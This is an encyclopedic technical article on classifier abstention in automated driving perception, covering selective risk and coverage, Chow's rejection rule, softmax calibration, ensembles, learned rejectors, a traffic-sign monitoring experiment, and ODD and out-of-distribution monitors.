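# Classifier abstention as a safety mechanism in automated driving and safety-critical perception

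## What it means for a perception system to reject an output, and why this is proposed for safety

Classifier abstention means letting a machine-learning model withhold an output. An ordinary classifier assigns every input, such as a camera image, to one of a fixed list of categories, so a network trained only on traffic signs will label a picture of a sofa as a traffic sign. A classifier that can abstain has one extra output, equivalent to "don't know", and each use of it is a rejection. Engineers have proposed abstention for automated driving, and for other tasks in which a wrong label can injure someone, because they expect a vehicle to handle a missing answer better than a wrong one, though whether it does depends on more than the classifier.

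### From sensor data to a manoeuvre

Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman's *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* divides an automated driving system into sensing, perception and control. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, lidars (which measure distance with laser light) and inertial sensors. Perception turns the data into a description of where the vehicle is, what else is in the scene, and where those things are. Control uses that description to plan the route, make tactical decisions such as whether to change lane, compute a trajectory and send the resulting signals to the drive-by-wire system.

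Classifiers and detectors are both parts of perception, and both are now usually deep neural networks, which learn their task from many labelled examples. A classifier takes an image, or a piece cut out of one, and returns a single category. A detector finds and classifies objects across the whole scene, returning a list of boxes, each with a position and a category. Semantic segmentation, a third function, assigns a category to every pixel. At a stop sign, the system draws a box around the sign in the image, labels it "stop", adds it to the scene description, and plans a trajectory that ends at the line. Some developers replace this whole chain with one network that maps sensor data to driving commands. Such a design has no obvious label to withhold, and Yatbaz and colleagues leave it out of their review.

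The designers of an automated driving system also define its operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, speed and location conditions it is built for, which might be motorways in daylight without snow. Perception can still be unreliable within the ODD. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that camera data have too many dimensions for anyone to validate a model over the complete domain. A vehicle that cannot continue its trip safely therefore needs a minimal risk condition it can move to, which is a stable state, usually a stop. At Level 3 of driving automation, a human driver must take over on request, while at Level 4 the system must reach the minimal risk condition without help. According to Yatbaz and colleagues, an alert about a perception error can start either process.

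### The selective classifier and its measures

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the standard formal description. A selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ is an ordinary classifier and $g$ is a selection function that assigns 1 or 0 to every input $x$. The system outputs the label $f(x)$ when $g(x) = 1$ and "don't know" when $g(x) = 0$. In practice, $g$ usually compares a reliability score with a threshold.

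Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that get a label, $\phi = E[g(x)]$. Selective risk is the error rate among those labels alone:

$$R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Here $y$ is the true category, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Rejecting more inputs lowers coverage and, if the score helps distinguish right labels from wrong ones, also lowers the selective risk.

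Safety researchers often measure errors as a share of all inputs, rather than of accepted inputs only. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues define the remaining error rate as the share of all inputs on which the model's label is wrong but accepted, meaning its confidence is above the threshold. This rate equals coverage times selective risk. Their remaining accuracy rate is the share of all inputs on which the label is correct and accepted. All other inputs are rejected, and rejecting a correct label is called a false rejection.

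Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images of traffic signs and gets 100 of them wrong. A selection function rejects 150 of the outputs, 75 of which are wrong.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 825 | 25 | 850 |
| Rejected | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The system accepts 850 of 1,000 outputs, so coverage is 85%. Of all 1,000 outputs, 825 are accepted and correct, a remaining accuracy rate of 82.5%, and 25 are accepted but wrong, a remaining error rate of 2.5%. The selective risk is 25 in 850, or 2.9%, because it counts only accepted outputs. Of the 150 rejected outputs, 75 were correct, so half of the rejections were false.

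The two measures that gave 2.5% and 2.9% can differ much more than they do here. If a selection function ignores the image and rejects half of the outputs at random, the remaining error rate falls from 10% to 5%, because half of the errors are rejected too, but the selective risk stays at 10%. *MetaErr* (2026), a paper on predicting the errors of neural networks, includes random selection as a control and reports that accuracy on the accepted images stayed the same however many of them the system accepted. A system can therefore have a low remaining error rate just because it rejects many outputs.

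In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2024), Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues tested AlexNet, an older image network, on small photographs of everyday objects and animals, after distorting 30% of the test images with noise, colour changes or rotation. AlexNet labelled 59.23% of the test images correctly and 40.77% wrongly. One rejection scheme, which checked both the input image and the output probability, removed about two thirds of the errors, leaving wrong labels on 13.9% of all test images. It also reduced the share labelled correctly to 33.68%. Dividing 13.9% by the 47.6% of images that still received a label gives a selective risk of about 29%. This is the share of accepted labels that were wrong, so it is the error rate that matters for a planner about to act on one.

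### From character recognition to cars

The reject option is much older than deep learning. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, designed a machine for reading characters corrupted by poor printing or device noise. It had one channel for each character and another for rejection, and one of his two design criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then set out the optimum rejection rule now known as Chow's rule. NIST, the US standards institute, later scored more than 40 character recognition systems for a conference on reading census forms. Some entrants supplied "rejection files" that marked each character image 1 if rejected and 0 if not. These files list the values of the function $g$, with 0 and 1 swapped.

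Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the idea to deep networks, using as their motivating example a driving network that disengages in advance and alerts the human driver, "hopefully not sleeping at that time". A character that a machine declines to read can wait for a clerk, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second, even if its classifier has not labelled the object ahead.

Research on uncertainty has tended to overlook this difference. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht, who both worked in the car industry, argue that object detection papers commonly cite safety as a reason to estimate uncertainty but seldom explain how the estimate would support safety engineering. That explanation is fairly short, and most of it comes from a field that predates machine learning.

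### Turning silent errors into announced omissions

Henne and colleagues give the example of a network that misclassifies a pedestrian as a static object. If the network's confidence is high, the control system plans as if the pedestrian will not move, and the outcome can be fatal. If the confidence is low, the same wrong label can come with a warning to the rest of the vehicle and trigger a fallback that avoids the collision.

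A later check may not catch a perception error. Engineers have long put safety monitors on robots. A typical one compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser senses, and intervenes when the gap is too small. Ferreira and colleagues explain why this does not carry over to road traffic. An emergency braking system may have to stop fully for a pedestrian but slow only slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser reading does not distinguish them. Stopping for everything the laser senses would be safe in a narrow sense but would make the car close to useless. The learned model has to make the distinction, and traditional monitors rely on its description of the scene without checking it, so some monitor has to check perception itself.

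Zoppi and colleagues draw on dependability engineering, the study of systems that keep working, or fail harmlessly, when a part of them fails. The field distinguishes content failures, in which a component delivers a wrong value, from omission failures, in which it delivers none. A misclassification is a content failure that is hard to detect, since a wrong "speed limit 80" has the same form as a right one and gives downstream components no sign of the error. Rejection converts some of these failures into omissions, which the surrounding system can detect. Zoppi and colleagues call the result a fail-controlled classifier. It never labels more inputs correctly than the original classifier, and it usually labels fewer. They accept this because they want the surrounding system, rather than the classifier, to be responsible for doubtful cases.

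Engineers know how to build a surrounding system that handles a classifier's rejected outputs. Railway equipment exchanges messages in regular cycles, and when a component sends nothing for many cycles in a row, the system treats it as faulty and goes to a safe state. Designers have used this principle for decades to include components they do not fully trust in trains and aircraft. An ordinary classifier fits badly into such a scheme because it always produces an output. When a car cannot classify a road sign confidently, Zoppi and colleagues suggest querying GPS data or alerting the driver to take control. Another option is a recovery block, an old software engineering technique, which passes the input to a second classifier, and if necessary a third, until one is confident enough.

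The argument for rejection is sound, but it applies only to outputs the system produces. If a detector misses a person altogether, there is no label to reject. Yatbaz and colleagues open their review with a 2018 case in which an automated Uber vehicle failed to detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle correctly, and the pedestrian died.

### Three premises

Even for a plain classifier, the argument requires that errors be recognisable while the vehicle is driving, that a safe alternative to the rejected output exist, and that rejections be rare enough to tolerate. Zoppi and colleagues accept versions of all three conditions, and their experiments, which they describe as preliminary, show how much can go wrong in recognising errors.

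A perception system doesn't have the true labels while driving, so a monitor has to infer errors from indirect signs. The most obvious sign is the model's own confidence. One test used a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to detect attacks in network traffic, with several kinds of attack left out of the training data. It misclassified 12.33% of the test cases. Rejecting every output with a probability below 0.8 reduced this only to 12.31%, because just 0.12% of outputs fell below that threshold and nearly all the errors were above it.

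In another of their tests, on readings from a control system with air and oil leaks, a separate checker for unfamiliar inputs reduced the error rate of a different tree-based classifier from 12.57% to 0.13%. Over 99% of the outputs it rejected were errors. This result is less reassuring because they had kept the oil leaks out of the classifier's training data, and unfamiliar cases made up about 12% of the test set, so the errors and the unfamiliar inputs were probably almost the same cases. The checker was also a decision tree, which learns from labelled examples, so it presumably needed examples of unfamiliar data, and nobody will have examples of everything that appears on a road.

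A perception system also has to recognise more than one kind of error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the right answer even from familiar data, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training examples. A score that works for one kind may not work for the other, or on a different dataset. *MetaErr* compared several methods and found that two recent ones, Energy and DDU, did well on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, but not consistently across datasets. The first premise therefore has to be shown for each model and each use, and a published benchmark is not enough to establish it.

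The measures used to evaluate rejection assume a safe alternative, which is easy to overlook. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that the remaining error rate and the remaining accuracy rate make sense on the assumption that the system has some safe backup strategy for low confidence. Neither rate accounts for what happens after a rejection. If the backup is a driver who needs several seconds to look up, a rejected label may be no safer than a wrong one, but the remaining error rate will be the same as with a safe backup. In their example of traffic signs and lights, Zoppi and colleagues say that a car can tolerate an occasional rejection provided that the correct recognition still comes early enough for braking or steering. They also note that an aircraft cannot simply stop. Its fallback has to keep it flying, which is harder to design than a halt.

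A classifier that rejects every output never makes an error, but it also keeps the vehicle permanently in fallback mode. Useful systems reject fewer outputs, though the published rejection rates are still substantial. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that, on a standard set of German traffic signs, some of the methods tested by Henne and colleagues kept the remaining accuracy rate above 80% with a remaining error rate below 0.1%. A remaining accuracy of just over 80% would mean rejecting almost one image in five. In the network-traffic test, the best scheme for the random forest reduced errors from 12.33% to 2.25% by rejecting 24.45% of all outputs, but nearly 59% of the rejected outputs were correct.

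Zoppi and colleagues treat false rejections mainly as a loss of availability, which seems too mild for a car. They expect a rejection in a pedestrian detector to trigger emergency braking, so a false one would make the car stop hard for no reason with traffic behind it. How many rejections a vehicle can tolerate depends on what each one triggers. Rejecting one image in five might be acceptable if the vehicle only has to look at the same sign again a moment later, but it would be absurd if the vehicle had to stop each time.

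## How a score and a threshold decide what is rejected

How readily a system should reject an output depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. Chow's 1970 rule defines this relationship exactly and shows what a score must provide. Neural networks provide only part of it.

### Chow's rule

Let a correct label cost 0, a wrong label 1 and a rejection $c$. For an input $x$, write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the true category is $y$. The classifier does best to pick the most probable category, and that label is wrong with probability $1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$. Since an error costs 1, this is also the expected cost of accepting the label. Rejecting it costs $c$ for certain, so the system should reject when

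$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x) > c$$

The threshold on the probability of error, $c$, therefore equals the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state the rule in an equivalent form and assume that $c$ is below 0.5, so the classifier never outputs a label that is more likely wrong than right.

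If an error is 50 times as bad as a rejection, then $c$ is 0.02, and the system rejects every label with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. If it accepted 100 signs that each had a 97% chance of being "speed limit 50", it would make 3 errors on average, which is as bad as 150 rejections. It should therefore reject all 100, even though an average of 97 of the labels would have been correct. If each rejection made the car brake hard, an error might be only five times as bad as a rejection, and the same rule would accept all 100.

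Real errors do not all cost the same. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades the possible confusions between signs by severity. Taking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign poses no safety risk, while reading a limit of 30 as 80 may lead to a serious accident. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, analyse the general version of the rule, which replaces the probability of error with the expected loss

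$$r(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \ell(y, f(x))$$

where $\ell(y, f(x))$ is the cost of outputting $f(x)$ when the truth is $y$. If only the speed limit confusion costs anything, a 3% chance of mixing up the two crossing signs is no reason to reject. A 3% chance that an "80" is really a "30" is reason enough when $c$ is 0.02. Most experiments on rejection nevertheless count every error as 1, which makes them simpler than any road.

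Setting $c$ is also awkward, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of choosing the costs for disengaging an autopilot. A designer can avoid choosing $c$ by fixing the highest acceptable selective risk and maximizing coverage, or by fixing the coverage and minimizing selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as the cost version, which is to reject every input whose expected loss exceeds a cut-off and, where necessary, decide at random whether to reject inputs exactly at the cut-off.

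Given this result, the score only has to rank the inputs correctly if the designer sets the threshold by measuring errors on labelled images. Computing the threshold from costs instead, as in the 2% example, requires a score that is a true probability of error.

### Why a network's probabilities are not the ones the rule needs

Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only when the probabilities are exact. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that if a model overestimates the probability of one category and underestimates that of another, a single threshold accepts too many labels of the first and too few of the second. No value of the threshold corrects both. They propose a separate threshold for each category and prove that, at any rejection rate, some set of such thresholds does at least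 as well as a single one. This follows directly, because a single threshold is the case in which all of them are equal. On images of farmland from optical and radar sensors, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at rejection rates up to 20%. But Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test data that they used for the comparison, which favours separate thresholds because there are more of them to adjust.

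A neural network classifier first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each category, known as a logit. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax outputs look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that labels with an output of 98% are right 98% of the time. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification with ten categories, the highest softmax output averaged 98.1% over 1,000 images, but the network was right on only 92.4% of them. The outputs implied an error rate of 1.9%, a quarter of the actual 7.6%. A 2% threshold applied to these outputs would accept many labels that Chow's rule would reject.

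Driving data show the same pattern. In *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022) plotted the softmax outputs for pedestrians, cars and cyclists in two public driving datasets, KITTI and Lyft Level 5. They found that the values clustered near 0 and 1, and warned that false detections can also get high scores.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues try to do without accurate probabilities, since Chow's rule only requires knowing whether the highest probability exceeds $1 - c$, where $c$ is the cost of a rejection. If $c$ is 0.2, the rule accepts the prediction whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. They therefore train one yes-or-no classifier per category to decide whether that category's probability is above $1 - c$, and reject the input if every answer is no. Because the training depends on $c$, a manufacturer that later changes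 $c$ has to train the classifiers again.

### Scores from a single pass

The simplest score is the highest softmax output. It requires only the classifier's own output and takes almost no computation, which is why *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a paper on confident failures of image classifiers, calls it the canonical baseline. Two similar scores are the margin between the top two categories and the entropy, which measures how widely the output spreads over all categories.

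The choice among these formulas matters very little. Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In *ShiftGuard*, the AUROCs of the highest softmax output and the entropy differed only in the third decimal place, and the two scores ranked the test images almost identically. Adding a measure of how far an image lay from the training data made error detection worse. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compared scores on 16 configurations of pretrained networks. The highest softmax output, a recalibrated version of it and the margin performed best on every dataset but one, where entropy was slightly better.

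Recalibration is meant to make softmax outputs match how often the predictions are correct. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that makes the correct labels of a held-out set of images most probable. For an overconfident network, this $T$ is above 1, which moves the outputs away from 0 and 1. The method adds one division per category at run time. The chosen label stays the same because the division does not change which logit is largest.

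Temperature scaling can bring a 2% threshold closer to its intended meaning. It does much less to improve the order of the inputs, which determines the errors the system rejects first. If a network gives a wrong label a probability of 99.9%, a higher temperature lowers it along with the probabilities of thousands of correct labels, so the error still ranks among them. *RAT* (2025), a paper on detecting misclassifications, identifies high probabilities on wrong labels as the main weakness of the softmax score. It proposes using the robust radius instead, which is roughly how much an image has to change before its label does, and describes this score as competitive on several benchmarks. Temperature scaling also depends on the held-out images used to fit the temperature $T$, so a value fitted on clear days may be wrong in fog.

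### Disagreement between networks, or within one

When one network is confidently wrong, a second can give a different answer. For a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks from different random starting points, run all of them on every image and average their softmax outputs. The highest average is the score. If three of five networks give "speed limit 30" 99% and two give it 1%, the average is about 60%, which is below most thresholds, so the result is rejected. Five networks need about five times the training and five times the computation on every frame. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) applies the idea to stop signs and uses the standard deviation of the networks' probabilities to measure uncertainty. It calls this a heuristic surrogate. That seems fair, because networks trained on the same images can also make the same mistake.

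The best recent evidence for ensembles comes from *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025). It compared plain softmax, temperature scaling, a network trained with an extra "abstain" category, and an ensemble of five, on two datasets of small everyday images and one of car models. It tested whether a small additional model could learn to predict errors better than each method's own score, which would mean the score had missed usable information. On the easiest dataset, the additional model could improve little on any method's score. On harder data, the ensemble's score was the only one it consistently failed to improve on. The paper treats a score that passes this test as practically ideal, but this goes too far, because a different additional model might have predicted errors better.

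*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* seems to contradict this, with an AUROC of 0.854 for ensembles of five against 0.851 for a single model. However, its ensembles used much less compute because they had five final layers on top of one shared network. All five layers received the same features, so if those features make a dog look like a cat, the extra layers don't help much.

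Monte Carlo dropout is another attempt to approximate an ensemble with less computation. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each step of training. The thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a Monte Carlo version in which the system keeps dropout on after training, passes the same image through the network many times with different units off, averages the softmax outputs and takes the highest average as the score. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead used the variance of the top category's output, with dropout only in the last fully connected layer. This did as well as plain softmax on the small CIFAR images but far worse on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, 10% of the accepted labels were wrong with plain softmax and more than 20% with dropout. A vehicle using this method would have to run the network repeatedly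 for a score that ranks its labels less reliably than plain softmax does.

Changing the image rather than the network has given better results. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* found that averaging the confidence over several altered copies of each image raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. No other consistency score it tested beat softmax, and it concludes that an output's stability mostly carries the same information as its confidence. Each copy requires another pass through the network, and designers of driving systems have to choose the alterations carefully, since mirroring a "turn left" sign produces a "turn right" sign.

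### Learning when to reject

Instead of deriving a score from a finished classifier, developers can train the rejection. SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2019, trains the classifier and its selection function together. Hasan, Abdar and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*, describe its three output branches, which share one network body. One branch predicts the category, another produces a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1 that says how far to accept the image, and an auxiliary branch predicts the category again. Training minimises

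$$\hat r(f, g) + \lambda \max(0,\, C - \hat\phi(g))^2$$

Here $\hat r$ is the average loss on accepted images, $\hat\phi$ is the coverage and $C$ is the designer's target coverage. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the network for accepting too few images. Without it, the network could reduce its loss by rejecting every difficult image. The auxiliary branch has to classify all training images, even those the selection branch rejects. Otherwise, training would focus too early on the easy fraction $C$ of the images, and the network would overfit to them. The designers discard the auxiliary branch after training, and the selection branch adds almost no computation at run time.

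The drawbacks arise during development. Hasan and colleagues note that finding a good $C$ can take several rounds of training on the whole dataset. Hendrickx and colleagues see an advantage in optimising prediction and rejection together, but point out that this takes detailed knowledge of the model and may require a new learning algorithm. A carmaker that buys a finished perception network from a supplier cannot optimise the two together.

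A separate monitor can learn where the network fails. Franc and colleagues show in theory that a model trained to predict the classifier's loss from examples will, with enough data and flexibility, order inputs correctly for any classifier, even one whose inner workings are unknown. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, chose a closely related target, the probability that the classifier gives to the true category. This probability equals the highest softmax output when the classifier is right and is always below 0.5 when it is wrong, however high the output for the wrong category. It would be an almost ideal score, but computing it requires the true label, so Corbière trains an auxiliary network, ConfidNet, to estimate it. He reports that ConfidNet predicted failures better than strong alternatives in image classification and segmentation.

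A monitor of this kind has to learn from the classifier's errors, so a good classifier gives it few examples. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a rejector that works independently of the classifier often performs suboptimally because it cannot always use the classifier's mistakes.

A recent example from driver monitoring uses much richer inputs. In *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026) use a small, fast model to recognise from video, heart rate and skin conductance whether a driver is under high demand. A second model estimates the probability that the fast one is right. Its inputs are the fast model's confidence, entropy and margin, the disagreement between predictions with and without the body signals, and the quality of those signals. Like Chow, Qiu and colleagues base the threshold on how bad each outcome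 is. They assign penalties to missed high-demand states, other errors, abstentions and delay, and choose the threshold that maximises the total benefit on held-out data.

The share of high-demand cases that the system wrongly accepted as low-demand fell from 17.37% to about 5%. Part of this gain depends on the warning or other intervention that each abstention triggers. Thresholds chosen on held-out data drifted from their intended balance in the groups where the system did worst.

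### A test on German traffic signs

In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (2022), Scholz, Hauer and colleagues at Infineon and TU Dresden report a small experiment that allows a direct comparison of a softmax threshold and a separate monitor on data relevant to driving. They object that a threshold on the softmax output cannot reject an error whose output lies above it. They argue that these confident errors are the dangerous ones, because nobody would rely on a label with a low probability anyway.

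They trained LeNet-5, a simple network design from 1998, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, where some of the 43 categories are almost ten times as frequent as others. The network had about 85,000 parameters and took images of 32 by 32 pixels. They held back 7,840 training images for the monitor, ran the trained classifier on them and computed its loss for each, $-\ln p_{\text{true}}$, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the output for the true category. They labeled images with a loss above a chosen value "reject" and the others "keep". The monitor, a second LeNet-5 of the same size, then learned to tell the two groups apart from the image alone. In operation, the monitor runs before the classifier, which doubles the computation for every sign it lets through.

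The loss cut was difficult to choose. A wrong label implies that $p_{\text{true}}$ is below 0.5 and the loss above 0.693, so a cut at 0.6 should put all the errors and few correct labels in the "reject" group, but the monitor did not learn this division properly. Scholz and colleagues concluded that the "reject" group needs enough examples, and lowered the cut to 0.005. This put every image with $p_{\text{true}}$ below 99.5% in the "reject" group, including many that the classifier labelled correctly. They compared the resulting monitor with a softmax threshold of 0.8 on the 12,630 official test images.

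| | No rejection | Softmax threshold | Loss-based monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0% | 14.81% | 44.69% |
| Remaining accuracy rate | 90.48% | 82.87% | 53.21% |
| Remaining error rate | 9.52% | 2.29% | 2.11% |
| Selective risk | 9.52% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Remaining error rate if the same share were rejected at random | 9.52% | 8.1% | 5.3% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published figures. Both methods do much better than chance. The monitor has the lower remaining error rate only because it rejects so much, and its selective risk is higher. It removed about 23 more errors from the test set than the threshold did, but it also discarded about 3,750 more correct labels.

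Scholz and colleagues were right that the threshold misses high-confidence errors. About a quarter of the classifier's errors had an output above 0.8, and the threshold accepted all of them. The monitor rejected some errors at every level of confidence. But it left almost as many errors in total as the threshold did, so it must have accepted many low-confidence errors that the threshold would have rejected. An obvious next step would be to use both, with the monitor checking only labels with an output above 0.8, but they report no such test.

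The softmax threshold also doesn't have to stay at 0.8. A system that can tolerate rejecting 45% of its inputs could use a much higher threshold, which would reject many of the errors that count as confident at 0.8. Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that softmax has the better trade-off between errors and correct labels. On their second dataset, small images of clothing, softmax left fewer errors than the monitor (1.94% against 2.08%) and rejected fewer inputs (29.04% against 37.09%).

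Chow's costs allow a direct comparison of the two systems. If an error counts as 1 and a rejection as $c$, the average total per image is $0.0229 + 0.1481c$ for the softmax system and $0.0211 + 0.4469c$ for the monitor. The monitor's total is lower only if $c$ is below about 0.006, that is, if an error counts more than 166 times as much as a rejection. At 50 to 1, the softmax total is clearly lower. Even at 200 to 1, the monitor's advantage would be doubtful, because a designer who weighted errors that heavily would not leave the softmax threshold at 0.8.

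The averages also don't show how results differed between sign categories. The monitor rejected every sign in three categories, all of them rare in the training data, so a car with this system would never read those signs. Confusion between speed limits, among the most dangerous mistakes a sign classifier can make, became only a little less common. In one or two other categories (the paper is inconsistent about the number), the error rate went up, although the classifier had handled them well on its own.

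The classifier was weak by the standards of its time. Scholz and colleagues cite other work that reached an error rate below 1% on the same signs with an improved LeNet, better image processing and measures against the imbalance between categories. They deliberately left out such steps to test the monitor without them. The improved network makes fewer errors than remain after either rejection method, and it labels every sign. It would also be harder to monitor, because at an error rate of 1% the 7,840 images held back for training would contain fewer than 80 mistakes for the monitor to learn from, compared with probably more than 700 from the weaker network.

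## Rejecting inputs the model was not built for

A softmax classifier scores the categories on its list only relative to one another, so it can strongly favour one of them even when the image shows something that is not on the list. Engineers therefore add monitors to detect inputs the model was not built for. "Not built for" can mean at least three things, and Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, assign a separate kind of monitor to each. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's internal values or outputs for signs that this particular model is failing on the input.

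For a car built for dry motorways in daylight, heavy rain would violate the ODD. An overturned lorry on a dry, sunny motorway would not, but the training data probably contain no such lorries. The network may also misclassify an ordinary van in perfect conditions, an error that only the out-of-model-scope monitor might detect.

### What each monitor measures

An ODD monitor usually compares measurements from other sensors with fixed limits. Dario and colleagues work on cameras that locate the runway for a landing aircraft. Their ODD requires the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and at most 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors can supply all these values, so the monitor can reject an image before the network processes it. Engineers can also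 verify and certify such rules much more easily than a neural network.

The monitor can only enforce limits that the vehicle has sensors for. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of rain that intensifies until it is outside the ODD. A vehicle that detects this can call a remote operator or head for a minimal risk condition. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes how a vehicle can also use ODD monitoring to restrict itself before it reaches the limit. But a vehicle that doesn't measure rain will keep driving outside its ODD. The landing system has a similar gap, because its ODD requires clear daylight without fog but the image data came with no weather information. Its monitor therefore checks only position and attitude.

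Even a complete ODD monitor does not catch the errors that the network makes inside the ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that some of these errors arise because developers train on an approximation of the ODD. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, but a European sign can be inside it and still be too rare in the training data.

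For cases like this, Dario and colleagues use an out-of-distribution monitor that analyses only the input image. They adapted it from a method in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). The method computes the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges of every training image, fits a statistical distribution to each property, and marks the extreme values, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor then rejects a new image if any of its four values is extreme. An image passes if all four are normal, whatever object it shows.

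Content requires a more complex method, such as an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on familiar images only, and the score is the reconstruction error

$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image. The expectation is that unfamiliar content will come out badly. If the autoencoder happens to rebuild a strange object well, the monitor accepts it. And since neither method uses any information about the classifier, both accept its errors on familiar images.

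Out-of-model-scope monitors do use the classifier. One common score starts from the features $h(x)$, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its logits. Developers record the average features $\mu_c$ of the training images in each category $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the features normally spread in each direction. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category:

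$$d(x) = \min_c\, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

A large distance leads to rejection. The energy score uses the logits $z_i$ instead:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Energy preserves information that softmax discards. With two categories, an image with logits of 10 and 2 gets the same softmax outputs as an image with logits of 3 and −5, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. Their energies are about −10 and −3, and the second image's is higher because it matched both categories less strongly. A third method, Outside-the-Box, records the range of every feature over the training images and rejects an image with any feature outside its range.

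Researchers usually present these methods as out-of-distribution detection. Dario and colleagues reclassify them because an unusual value inside the network can come from a strange image or from the network processing a normal one incorrectly. The terminology is still unsettled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out-of-model-scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features its output normally relies on, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident.

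### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea of a model's scope, defined as the set of inputs that the model gets right. A safety monitor should reject everything outside this set. Guérin and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for being out of scope, because models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. Ferreira and colleagues, whose group overlaps with theirs, take the same view in their survey.

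The counts in this table are invented to show the consequence.

| Invented counts | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Unfamiliar input | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

A perfect out-of-distribution monitor would reject all 100 unfamiliar inputs and nothing else. This would remove 40 of the 90 errors, but the other 60 rejections would be false, because the classifier was right on those inputs. The remaining 50 errors would leave a selective risk of 5.6%.

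It is also unclear when an input counts as unfamiliar. As Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. They see no objective point at which the brightened images become out-of-distribution, whereas anyone with labelled images can count the network's errors.

To test the proxy, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector in 54 scenarios. The scenarios covered three image datasets, each paired with nine kinds of unfamiliar images and two network designs. The unfamiliar images showed new categories, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes designed to fool the network. Even with new categories, where the network is wrong by definition, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most scenarios, and it missed more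 with the other kinds.

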